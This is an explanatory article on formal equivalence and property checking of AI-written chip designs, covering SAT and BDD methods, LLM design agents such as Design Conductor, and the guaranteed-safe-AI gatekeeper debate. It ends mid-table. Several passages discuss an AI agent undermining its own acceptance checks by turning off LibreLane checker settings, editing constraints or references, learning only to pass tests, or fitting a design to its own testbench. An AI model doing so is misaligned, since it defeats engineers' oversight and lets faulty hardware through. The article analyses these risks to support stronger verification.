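# Formal equivalence and property checking of AI-generated hardware designs

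## How a chip is designed, and where an automatic check can refuse a design

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program or circuit does. In chip design it takes two main forms. Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit give the same outputs for every permitted input, or finds an input on which they differ. Formal property verification proves that a circuit obeys a stated rule in every state it can reach, or finds a run that breaks the rule. Chip companies adopted both long before language models could write code, largely because the software that turns a design into logic gates can contain errors. AI systems now write, restructure and lay out circuits too, and engineers can also use the same proofs to decide whether to accept a design whose author nobody has reason to trust.

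### From a sentence to silicon

A digital circuit consists of logic gates, which compute simple functions of signals that are either 0 or 1, and registers, which hold their bits until a clock ticks and then load new ones. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design flow as a series of increasingly concrete versions of the design, from requirements to finished silicon. A two-input multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of two inputs, is small enough to illustrate most of these versions.

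The specification states what the circuit should do. For the selector, one sentence is enough: when the input s is 0, the output y equals a, and when s is 1, y equals b. Real specifications run to many pages of text, tables and timing diagrams.

From the specification an engineer, or nowadays a language model, writes register-transfer-level code (RTL). RTL describes the circuit as registers and the logic that computes their next values at each clock tick. Most of it is in Verilog or its successor SystemVerilog:

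```verilog
module selector (input a, input b, input s, output y);
  assign y = s ? b : a;
endmodule
```

The middle line means "y is b if s is 1, otherwise a". This selector has no registers, but a version that held its output until the next tick would have one.

A synthesis program then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of connected gates and registers. Four gates will do here:

```verilog
not g1 (ns, s);       // ns is the opposite of s
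and g2 (t0, a, ns);   // lets a through when s is 0
and g3 (t1, b, s);    // lets b through when s is 1
or  g4 (y, t0, t1);
```

The next stage is physical design, which *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides into floorplanning, placing the gates, building the network that carries the clock, and routing the wires. It produces a layout, a file of geometric shapes for each layer of the chip. After a final set of checks, called signoff, the company sends the layout for manufacture, a step called tapeout. Nobody can edit the circuit after that. When the chips come back, engineers test whether they work.

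### What each check compares

At most of these handovers, a program can compare the new version with an earlier one or with a set of rules. The open-source tools below are those that ocdcpro's *Digital Flow* and its companion pages assign to each stage. Large companies mostly buy commercial tools instead, such as Synopsys Formality and Cadence Conformal for equivalence checking.

| Version | Tool | What it compares |
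|---|---|---|
| Specification | none | People read it |
| RTL | Verilator (as a linter) | The code with rules of correct and safe usage |
| RTL | Verilator or Icarus Verilog (as a simulator) | Outputs with expected outputs, on chosen inputs |
| Netlist | Yosys EQY | The netlist with the RTL, on all permitted inputs |
| Placed and routed design | OpenSTA | Signal delays with the time the clock allows |
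| Layout | Magic, KLayout | Shapes with the factory's manufacturing rules |
| Layout | Netgen | The circuit extracted from the shapes with the netlist |

LibreLane, an open-source system that runs such tools in order, can refuse a design automatically. Its standard flow has 78 steps, according to ocdcpro's *Librelane Flow*, and 19 of them are "checkers" that inspect the results of earlier steps and raise an error if something is wrong. Some stop the run at once, for example when the linter finds a coding error or synthesis fails to match a gate to a real component. Others let the run continue and fail it at the end, for example when the layout doesn't match the netlist or a signal arrives too late. One checker compares two copies of the finished layout, written separately by Magic and KLayout, because a difference would mean that one of the programs has it wrong.

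The first row of the table matters most for what follows, because no tool compares RTL with a specification in prose. Somebody has to translate the prose into something a program can use, such as a list of expected outputs, a set of formal rules or a trusted design. The tool then checks the RTL against that translation.

### Testing some inputs and proving all of them

Suppose a designer swaps a and b in the selector by mistake. The circuit still gives the right answer when a and b are equal, which happens in four of the eight possible combinations of a, b and s. A testbench is a program that simulates a design on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with expected ones. It will catch the mistake only if it includes a case where a and b differ.

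A circuit with three input bits can be tested on all eight combinations. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 128 input bits, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible input pairs. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe. So engineers test a tiny sample, chosen using judgement, random generation and measures of coverage. Zheng and colleagues note that no single coverage measure can establish that the sample was enough.

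A proof covers every pair without testing each one separately. The engineer supplies a trusted reference design, called the "golden" design. The checking program builds a logical formula that is true exactly when the reference and the new circuit produce different outputs. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. If the solver finds such an assignment, the result is a counterexample, an input on which the check fails. For the swapped selector, one counterexample is a = 1, b = 0 and s = 0, where y should be 1 but is 0. If the solver proves that no such assignment exists, the two circuits agree on every input. Solvers rule out large groups of inputs at once, but on some circuits they run out of time.

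An engineer without a reference design can instead write properties, which are rules about the circuit's behaviour over time, usually written as SystemVerilog assertions. For example, "whenever s is 0, y equals a" is a property of the selector, but it doesn't fully describe the selector, because a bare wire from a to y also satisfies it. Equivalence and property proofs both hold only under their constraints, which are the assumptions about inputs that the engineer has declared. Constraints are often necessary because many circuits only need to work with neighbouring circuits that follow an agreed protocol. But a careless constraint can let a faulty design pass, as the swapped selector would if the engineer assumed that a and b were always equal.

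YosysHQ's *Getting Started*, the introductory guide to EQY, gives a small example of the tool rejecting a design. The reference design is NERV, a simple RISC-V processor core with a separate shifting circuit for each of six shift instructions. A revised core uses one shifter for all six, which should save gates, but it has a deliberate error. It reads six bits of the shift amount from a register instead of the five that RISC-V specifies. EQY split the comparison into 44 parts, failed to prove one, and produced a counterexample after 18 seconds. In the counterexample, an instruction shifts the value 0xE0000000 left by an amount whose lowest five bits equal 2 and whose lowest six equal 34. The correct result is 0x80000000, but the revised core gave zero. With the error removed, EQY proved the two cores equivalent in 21 seconds.

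A tester who tried every shift from 0 to 31 places, the natural range, would have missed the error because the sixth bit is zero in all of those numbers. Random 32-bit values would have exposed it quickly. Successful testing depends on a guess about where the mistake lies, which the proof did not need.

### Accepting a design from an author nobody trusts

If a check covers every permitted input, it seems not to matter who wrote the design or how well they understood it. This is the argument for accepting machine-made circuits on their output alone, and it rests on four premises about chip design.

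A digital design has finitely many states. A circuit with n one-bit registers can be in at most 2^n of them, so a program could always determine, given enough time, whether the circuit can reach a bad state. Few other engineered systems have this property. The second version of the *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026 for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), treats systems with continuous or infinite state spaces as a research problem still to solve. Even a finite number of states can be so large that a program may not find the answer before tapeout, when the design is sent for manufacture. The 32 registers of 32 bits that hold a small RISC-V processor's working values already allow up to 2^1024 combinations, and Zheng and colleagues count the explosion of states among the chief limits on formal methods.

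The design must also have an exact meaning. A netlist has one, at least for its logic, because every gate is a fixed function of 0s and 1s. RTL nearly does, but Verilog has an extra value, x, for a signal that may be 0 or 1, and a checker's developers must decide how to compare it. In EQY, according to YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, an x in the reference counts as equal to any value in the new design. This is a reasonable choice, but the proof depends on it.

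Proof also costs money, since it takes specialists and computing time, and most software projects will not pay for it. Chipmakers have more reason to pay because a mistake that reaches silicon can force a respin, a further manufacturing run to correct the flaw. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that verification of all kinds consumes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. They also cite a 2024 industry survey in which the average project had over 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 designers. Siemens, which sells a tool for exhaustively comparing RTL with the final implementation, calls that comparison "mandatory" for field-programmable chips. The spending on verification shows that the industry will pay heavily to avoid errors, but it is weaker evidence that the industry will pay for proof, since simulation remains the dominant method.

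The last premise, that suitable checkers already exist, has the best support. Engineers have long distrusted the synthesis program, which is large and rewrites the logic aggressively, so they check its netlist afterwards instead of auditing its code. YosysHQ lists this check among EQY's purposes. The same check works unchanged when a language model proposes the netlist or restructures existing RTL. The tools are most mature for this kind of comparison. According to the textbook extract O'Reilly's *9.5.1. Equivalence checking*, commercial equivalence checkers typically compare a design's RTL with its gate-level netlists. But when a model writes RTL from an English description, there may be no earlier version to compare it with.

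The argument also requires that the untrusted author be unable to influence the check. LibreLane's *Built-in Steps and their Configuration Variables* lists an on/off setting for most of the checkers. For instance, LibreLane refuses a layout that does not match its netlist only if ERROR_ON_LVS_ERROR is on, which is the default. An AI agent allowed to edit the configuration could turn this setting off, and one allowed to write its own constraints or alter the reference could also undermine the check.

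### The gatekeeper idea and its critics

AI safety researchers have proposed this arrangement for far more than chips. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system or its output meets the specification, relative to the world model. The verifier must approve each output before it is used, and the AI system itself can remain uninterpretable. The paper traces this three-part structure back as far as a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon described in 1961.

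The word "gatekeeper" comes from the original ARIA programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). *Safeguarded AI* called for AI systems to supply proof certificates with their work, so that a checker simple enough for people to verify formally could confirm the result. Most chip flows don't meet this standard. An engineer who accepts a commercial tool's verdict of "equivalent" without a proof certificate is trusting a large program.

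The example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* closest to chip design is a language model translating a program from C to Rust. The specification is mainly that the two programs are equivalent, and the world model consists only of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. In a chip flow, the reference design supplies the specification, the declared constraints serve as the world model, and the equivalence checker is the verifier. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued for preferring proof when the author is an AI, because a model trained to pass tests may learn to satisfy only the tests, and a checker that requires correctness in all cases is much harder to game.

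In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in its software, but the proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson also asks how anyone given a machine and a proof can know that the machine is the one in the proof, with the same transistors and wires, no manufacturing defects and no hidden backdoor. Chip designers can partly answer this by comparing the layout with the netlist before manufacture, but that comparison checks only the layout file and cannot establish what the factory made.

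The other half of the objection concerns the model and specification that a proof relies on. Dickson expects AI to help with proving but sees much less evidence that it will help with modelling and specification, which are harder. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit", and someone must still show that the model matches reality. The proposal's supporters concede much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for what people want can fail once a system optimises for it, and Ammann writes that as proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them.

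How much this difficulty matters in chip design depends on the job. When an AI system restructures a circuit that already works, the old circuit is the specification. This largely removes the difficulty, but it also means the check can't reveal errors in the old circuit. When the system writes RTL from prose, the difficulty fully remains. If the selector's specification had been "s chooses between a and b", both the correct circuit and the swapped one would have satisfied it.

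Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson in the comments on the post. He agreed with most of the specific points but concluded that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. An untrusted AI would then supply code or hardware designs with proofs that they meet specified goals, and trusted machines would check the proofs with little computation, though somebody would still have to specify the goals.

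## Language models that write and build hardware designs

The best-documented AI systems of 2026 deliver their designs with test results rather than the proofs Omohundro proposed. Even so, some of them can turn a page of requirements into a finished layout for a small processor.

### How a model learns to write Verilog

Verilog is text, so a language model learns it as it learns English or Python, by predicting what comes next in a large collection of documents. Zheng and colleagues describe two early specialised systems. VeriGen was a set of open models trained further on Verilog, while AutoChip passed compiler and simulator errors back to a model so that it could try again. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes a 2023 Nvidia system that answered engineers' questions, wrote short pieces of code and summarised bug reports. In the Chip-Chat project, a language model helped to design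 a microcontroller that reached tapeout on a shared SkyWater 130-nanometre production run, according to *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026).

Training on existing code teaches a model to imitate that code, mistakes included. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of tasks, an automatic check scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, which in simplified notation is:

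```
loss = −average( verify(y, y*) ) + β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)
```

Here y is the model's answer, y* is the trusted solution, and verify is the check's score, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The second term measures how far the model in training (π_θ) has drifted from a fixed earlier version (π_ref), and β sets the penalty for drifting. For Verilog, verify can be a compiler, a simulation or an equivalence check. VeriReason, a 2025 project cited in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026), uses a testbench.

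Because verify is an ordinary program, the model has no learned judge to fool, but Dalrymple's worry about models that learn only to pass the tests still applies. A weak testbench lets a faulty circuit through and also rewards the model for producing more like it.

*ChipMATE* (2026) describes a way to check generated Verilog without a trusted testbench. One model writes the Verilog, another writes a Python version of the same circuit, and the system compares the outputs of the two versions. If both versions get the specification wrong in the same way, their outputs will still match.

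### Putting the model in a loop with chip tools

An agent is a language model connected to other programs. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text. The model can edit the design again after a compiler error, a failed simulation or a report that a signal arrives too late, and this loop can run for days.

*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a controlled study in which unstructured agent loops could do worse at writing Verilog than a single attempt with a careful prompt. Some systems therefore add structure to the loop. ACE-RTL, for example, combines a model specialised in RTL with a general reasoning model and divides the work among a generator, a reflector and a coordinator.

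The language an agent works in can also affect how fast its circuits run. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents design circuits through high-level synthesis, in which a compiler turns a program in a language such as C++ into RTL, and then refine the RTL. Over 11 tasks, these circuits ran 2.6 times as fast on average as those that agents wrote directly in RTL.

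Layout was harder for the models of mid-2026. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), which tested 11 leading models on 353 physical design tasks, found a substantial gap between understanding the concepts and doing the work with real tools. People often finish the work. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition in which students used a language model to write and revise RTL, and used simulators, synthesis, timing analysis and layout checks to determine whether each revision was acceptable. The organisers submitted eleven designs for fabrication, nine of which had been finished by mentors and professional engineers.

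### Design Conductor builds a processor

The startup Verkor published a much more autonomous example in March 2026. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a RISC-V processor core, VerCore, in 12 hours without human help.

*An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the document that sets the design's requirements. The core must run RISC-V's basic 32-bit instructions and multiplication in a five-stage pipeline, averaging no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The goals are a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a benchmark for small processors. The layout must use ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The reference for testing is Spike, a program that simulates the RISC-V instruction set.

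Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote the RTL and a testbench for each module, and moved on only when the module passed. Next it assembled the core and ran test programs on both the simulated core and Spike, comparing register contents and memory accesses. The programs included the MD5 hash function and CoreMark. After they all passed, the agent ran synthesis and layout, read the timing reports and revised the RTL to make the core faster. It took several variants of the core to layout before settling on one that loses a single cycle when a branch is taken.

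The comparison with Spike exposed a serious bug. A pipelined processor fetches the instructions after a jump before the jump takes effect, and must then discard, or "flush", them. An early version of VerCore did not. In one test, a jump at address 0x2008 should have led to 0x2020. Spike's next register write put 0x3224 in register x2, but the core wrote 0x300c to x5. That value came from the instruction at 0x200c, which should not have run. The agent converted the recorded signals to a table, traced the bad write back through the pipeline, and found that the core detected the jump correctly but did not cancel the instructions it had already fetched. After a fix, the agent ran the tests again.

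The final core reached 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz goal, and scored 3261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues also report that the models sometimes treated Verilog, which describes hardware that operates in parallel, as if it were a program running line by line. In one case the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest signal path. The agent eventually corrected such mistakes using timing reports. It had more trouble making up for a missing requirement. Without the limit on cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a processor that was much slower on branches.

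### What the tests established

Krishna and colleagues call the layout "verified", but they report no formal proof, either of properties of the core or of equivalence between its RTL and its netlist. The evidence that VerCore is correct is that it matched Spike on the programs the agent ran.

Almost any program containing a jump would expose the flush bug. Rarer faults appear only under an unusual combination of events, such as a branch arriving while a multiplication is in progress. Design Conductor's review listed that case and traced it by hand, but a proof would have covered every such combination. YosysHQ maintains riscv-formal, an open-source set of formal checks for RISC-V processors. Its *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* warns that standard testbenches and even booting Linux are poor tests of some details of instruction behaviour.

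Spike was a trusted reference from outside the project, but the agent wrote the testbench that compared the core with it. The design proposal records one case where the agent fitted the design to the check. The design blocks a signal for writes to register x0 "to avoid x0 writes in spike_checker". This is harmless, because x0 always holds zero, but a stricter acceptance check would use a testbench that the agent could not write or change.

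When an agent adds new instructions to a processor, there may be no outside reference to check the design against. *LACE* (2026) describes a system in which language models write RISC-V extensions. Comparing such a design with a simulator would require someone to extend the simulator too, and if a language model did that, the reference could be wrong. LACE therefore uses riscv-formal, which requires heavy computation and may not scale to high-performance processors.

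When Tom's Hardware published *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, VerCore existed only in simulation and as a layout file. The layout uses ASAP7, which is not a production process, so a real chip would need a new one. Verkor planned to release the RTL by the end of April 2026 and to demonstrate the core that summer on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Nobody appears to have independently audited or fabricated VerCore since the article was published. Tom's Hardware also reported that no AI-designed chip existed in physical silicon, which overlooks Chip-Chat.

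A similar result from an independent researcher is the nearest thing to outside confirmation. Hsu (2026), in *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, used publicly available Claude models to build a five-stage RISC-V core without multiplication. The core met timing at 1.50 GHz in the same academic kit. Four runs, including a simpler core and two further layouts, cost $9.80 in model usage and took 2 hours 34 minutes.

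Hsu tested the simpler core against Spike, then compared the pipelined core with the simpler one, and finally compared a simulation of each finished netlist with its RTL. All 40 standard tests passed at every stage. The comparison with Spike is weaker evidence than Hsu suggests. The instruction counts of Spike and the simpler core differed by 4,991 on every test, which Hsu takes to show that they executed the same sequence. A constant difference can't establish that, although the tests also check their own results. Hsu states that simulating the netlist on 40 tests is not a formal equivalence check, and lists one as a natural next step. Ten earlier runs had averaged 2.8 known RTL bugs each, though they may have contained others.

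### Larger designs

Critics of VerCore pointed out that public RISC-V cores were probably in the models' training data. Verkor's team considers the objection specious, but its next paper offers a better answer. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports four designs from a new version of the agent, built on models released in April 2026. The largest, VerTQ, speeds up language models by compressing the data they keep in memory about earlier text. The team knew of no existing hardware for the algorithm it implements. VerTQ has 5,129 floating-point units and took the agent about 80 hours. The agent also wrote the detailed specification.

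The checks grew along with the designs, but they remained simulations:

| Design | Reference or method | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|
| VerTQ | Python implementations | All 36 layers of a small language model, with a context of 64 tokens |
| Encryption core | Python cryptography library | Official test vectors and about 100,000 random ones |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | Model based on Python's NumPy library | 918,000 test vectors |
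| Network switch that adds up data in transit | Agent-written testbenches | About 23,000 packets |

The adder takes two 32-bit numbers, so there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible input pairs. The agent tested at most one in 20 trillion of these, though it chose many of those it tested to cover known difficult cases.

VerTQ's arithmetic was less precise than the reference, so small differences were normal. The agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were acceptable rounding, but one came from a faulty approximation in the unit that computes exponentials. Requiring exact equality with the reference was therefore too strict a test for this design, and somebody had to decide how much error to allow.

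The team names human review as the main bottleneck, and a startup's claim from November 2026 will need a good deal of it. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the agent-designed Frostbite processor delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core, and 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. Both figures come from tests before manufacture.

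### What the tool companies sell

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offered agents by late 2026. Burke (2026), an analyst, describes their July announcements in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*. Synopsys presented an agent that takes a specification and a design, writes a test plan, runs tests until they reach the desired coverage, and debugs the failures. Two months later it introduced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents. Autopilot was due to be generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026) in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

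Cadence's ChipStack agent also handles verification, and other Cadence products cover layout, analog design and circuit boards. At the Computex trade show in June, Cadence announced that ChipStack had reached "Level 5 autonomy". Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* describes the new capability as running simulations in automated workflows. Siemens has made narrower claims for its Fuse agent, which checks its decisions against conventional physics-based tools as it works. Fuse's main reported gain is in characterising cell libraries, which means working out the electrical behaviour of the standard gates used to build chips.

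The agents choose tests, configure tools and propose repairs, but simulators, formal tools and layout checkers still produce the verdicts. Downing makes this point about all the new AI agents in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*.

The performance figures come almost entirely from the sellers. Synopsys claims to reach validated RTL up to 50 times faster, and Cadence claims a factor of more than 40. GamesBeat's *Cadence unleashes ChipStack AI Super Agent for chip design* includes a launch statement from a customer that tried ChipStack on three design blocks for three months and reported a much smaller gain, up to four times less verification time. These figures may not measure the same thing, and a launch testimonial is hardly independent either. Burke, whose firm discloses that it works with companies in the article, was still waiting for named customers and "audited baselines"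 behind the Synopsys figure. None of these numbers measures how many bugs the agents missed.

In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, Siemens and the Wilson Research Group report survey responses from 604 participants in their 2026 industry study. Of these, 82.8% said they used AI or machine learning beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The most common uses were debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or explaining its results.

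The 82.8% counts teams that use AI, not just those that use language models. The survey's definition of AI may include established machine-learning and optimisation methods, some of which are much older than the current agents. Synopsys's *Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained* dates the deployment of DSO.ai, the company's tool for searching among design options, to 2018. A team that had used such a tool for years could count as an AI user without ever having used a language model to write Verilog.

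## Combinational and sequential equivalence checking

Neither Design Conductor's processor nor Hsu's had an equivalence proof. The difficulty of such a proof depends mainly on whether the two designs have the same registers. If they do, a checker can use combinational equivalence checking, which compares just the logic between the registers. If the registers have been moved, merged or re-encoded, the checker needs sequential equivalence checking, which is much harder and involves reasoning about behaviour over time.

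### Comparing logic that has no memory

The outputs of a combinational circuit depend only on its present inputs. Suppose the reference design computes f = ab + a'c, where ab means "a and b", + means "or" and a' means "not a". This selector outputs b when a is 1 and c when a is 0. An optimising program replaces it with g = ab + a'c + bc. Designers sometimes add the extra term, bc, because without it the output can flicker when b and c are both 1 and a changes.

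To compare the two designs, the checker builds a third circuit called a miter. It connects the same inputs to both and feeds each pair of corresponding outputs into an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. An OR gate combines the results into one signal, and the designs are equivalent exactly when that signal is 0 for every input. These designs have only one output, so the signal is f ⊕ g, where ⊕ means exclusive-or. The table also includes h = ab + a'c + b, a faulty version missing the c in its last term.

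| a b c | f | g | f ⊕ g | h | f ⊕ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two circuits agree on all eight rows. The faulty one differs from f only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and that input is the counterexample.

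For larger circuits the checker writes a formula instead of a table. It turns each gate into clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. The gate t = ab becomes three clauses:

```
(t' + a)   (t' + b)   (t + a' + b')
```

The first two clauses prevent t from being 1 unless a and b are both 1, and the third forces t to be 1 when they are. A final clause sets the miter's output to 1, and the SAT solver searches for values that satisfy every clause.

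We can show that f and g are equivalent without checking all eight rows. Since g contains every term of f, the outputs can differ only if f is 0 and g is 1. The term bc must then be 1, so b and c are both 1. For f to be 0, ab and a'c must both be 0. With b and c at 1, the first requires a to be 0 and the second requires a to be 1, so no such assignment exists and the circuits are equivalent. Applying the same reasoning to h leads to the counterexample instead of a contradiction. A real solver works in much the same way. It chooses values, follows their consequences, and records a new clause whenever it reaches a contradiction, so that it doesn't repeat the choices that led there.

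### Binary decision diagrams and SAT sweeping

An older method avoids the search by using a binary decision diagram (BDD), which represents a function as a series of tests on its inputs, always in the same order. The diagram for f tests a first. If a is 1, it tests b and gives b's value, and if a is 0, it tests c and gives c's value. The program merges identical parts of the diagram and removes tests that make no difference. Each function then has exactly one diagram for a given input order, so g has the same three tests as f, while h has a different diagram with four.

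Comparing the diagrams is trivial, but building them may not be. Müller, Qayyum and colleagues explain in *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models* that a diagram's size depends on the order of the inputs, that finding the best order is NP-complete, and that construction can take exponential time even when the finished diagram is small. For some circuits, the number of construction steps can be bounded in advance. Müller and colleagues fitted polynomials to the step counts for three types of adder, then had language models write scripts to prove the bounds. GPT-5's scripts succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

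BDDs dominated until about 2000, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*. They ran out of memory on large arithmetic circuits, and SAT solvers gradually took over. The solvers needed help too, because a miter made from two whole netlists is often too hard to solve in one go. The usual help is SAT sweeping, which works through the two designs from inputs to outputs:

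1. Simulate both designs on many random inputs and record the value of every internal signal.
2. Group the signals that always had the same value. These are candidates for equivalence.
3. Starting near the inputs, ask the SAT solver whether each candidate pair can ever differ.
4. If not, merge the two signals into one, which makes the rest of the miter smaller.
5. If they can, use the counterexample as a further test input, which may separate other candidates too.

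By the time the checker reaches the outputs, the designs may have merged almost completely, leaving little to prove. In one industrial arithmetic circuit, Chen and colleagues ran about a million rounds of random simulation in under 0.1 seconds, which left 113 candidate pairs, or 48 after removing structural duplicates. A SAT solver failed to prove ten of these within an hour each. A method that in effect tries every input combination, many at a time, proved each of the ten in 132 seconds or less. That method was useless for pairs with many inputs, but the solver typically proved those in under a hundredth of a second. The team's checker chooses between the two methods, and on 50 industrial circuits it proved 23 more than the corresponding command in ABC, a widely used academic tool. Arithmetic circuits remain difficult to check, and multipliers are the standard hard case.

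Sweeping works only if the designs have internal signals in common. According to *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026), miters are easy to solve when many internal points match, but aggressive synthesis destroys this similarity. Golson, an engineer, ran two commercial checkers on dozens of pairs of netlists for *Golson's Comparison Of Formality vs. Chrysalis Design VERIFYer* (2002). When the two netlists had the same structure, a design of 100,143 cells took 6 to 12 minutes. When the structures differed, Design VERIFYer had not finished two designs of 26,780 cells after 531 hours, and Golson stopped it. Formality proved each in about 40 minutes, and it checked a design of 1.28 million cells in 3.9 hours.

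So the number of gates is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The checker has plenty of matching points when a model makes many small changes to an existing netlist, but may have very few when a model writes the same function from scratch, even if the new circuit is smaller.

### Splitting a chip at its registers

Real chips have memory, so their outputs depend on everything that has happened since reset. Most checkers avoid this complication by matching registers. If every register in the reference design has a counterpart in the new one, the checker can treat each register's output as an extra input to the logic and each register's input as an extra output. This splits the comparison into separate combinational problems, one for each register and each chip output. Golson's largest design had 165,728 registers, so the tool could check roughly that many small pieces of logic instead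 of a machine with up to 2^165,728 states.

This is a proof by induction. If all matched registers hold equal values now and the logic feeding each pair is equivalent, they will hold equal values after the next tick, and therefore after every later tick. The proof also needs a starting point at which the registers agree, and a combinational check doesn't establish one. *Seqver*, a 2006 paper by Kaiss, Goldenberg and colleagues about an Intel tool, gives an example in which two designs put different logic in front of a register whose clock is stuck at 0. The register never loads anything, so its next value always equals its present one and the check passes, even though neither design can ever leave an unknown starting state.

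Philipson (2001), in *Survey compares formal verification tools*, reports that commercial checkers find the pairs by name first, then by structure and function. The user can also supply renaming rules or match any remaining pairs by hand. If the tool then checks every pair, a wrong match can't by itself produce a false proof, but it usually produces a false mismatch.

Correctly matched registers can also produce false mismatches. Suppose the logic feeding two registers ensures that they always hold opposite values. Cutting the design at the registers removes this constraint, so the checker may report a difference that arises only when both hold 1. The engineer then has to add the constraint back as a property. Kaiss and colleagues describe an Intel block that needed hundreds of such properties, and they warn that two false properties can both pass if the tool assumes each one while proving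 the other.

### Changes that break the match

Retiming moves registers across logic to shorten the slowest path between them, or to save registers. Suppose registers a and b feed an AND gate. A synthesis program can replace both with one register, c, after the gate. The circuit still gives the same outputs at the same times, but c has no counterpart in the original because it holds the value of "a AND b".

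Re-encoding has the same effect. A three-state controller can store its state as a binary number in two registers or use one register per state. The second option, called one-hot encoding, uses more registers but often simpler logic. Adding a pipeline stage also changes the latency, delaying every result by a tick. The two designs are then no longer strictly equivalent, and someone has to tell the checker how many ticks late to read the new outputs.

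KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava (2014), in *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence*, found all of these except re-encoding in ordinary work on Intel graphics chips, mostly as fixes for signals that arrived too late. They also used sequential checks for clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock to idle registers. For these checks, engineers may need to compare the designs only when the outputs matter.

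A company that has only a combinational checker must either forbid such changes or rerun its simulations after each one. *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, a 2006 IBM paper by Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, reports that designers often accepted a worse design to avoid the risk of a late bug. Forbidding these changes would also severely limit an AI agent told to make a processor faster, because moving work between pipeline stages is one of the most useful changes it can make.

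### Two machines as one

For a sequential check, the tool joins the two designs into a single product machine. Both designs receive the same inputs, and the machine's state, called a joint state, consists of the values of all the registers in both designs. The designs are equivalent if their outputs agree in every joint state that the machine can reach from its starting state, whatever the inputs. Joint states that it can't reach don't matter, but most of the work is proving that they are unreachable.

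A counter that cycles through three states makes a small example. The binary version has registers q1 and q0, and the one-hot version has h2, h1 and h0. Both output 1 on every third tick. Their next values are:

```
binary:    q1 ← q0     q0 ← (not q1) and (not q0)     output = q1
one-hot:   h2 ← h1     h1 ← h0     h0 ← h2            output = h2
```

Five registers allow 2^5 = 32 joint states. Starting from reset, the product machine visits only three of them:

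| Count | q1 q0 | h2 h1 h0 | Both outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 |
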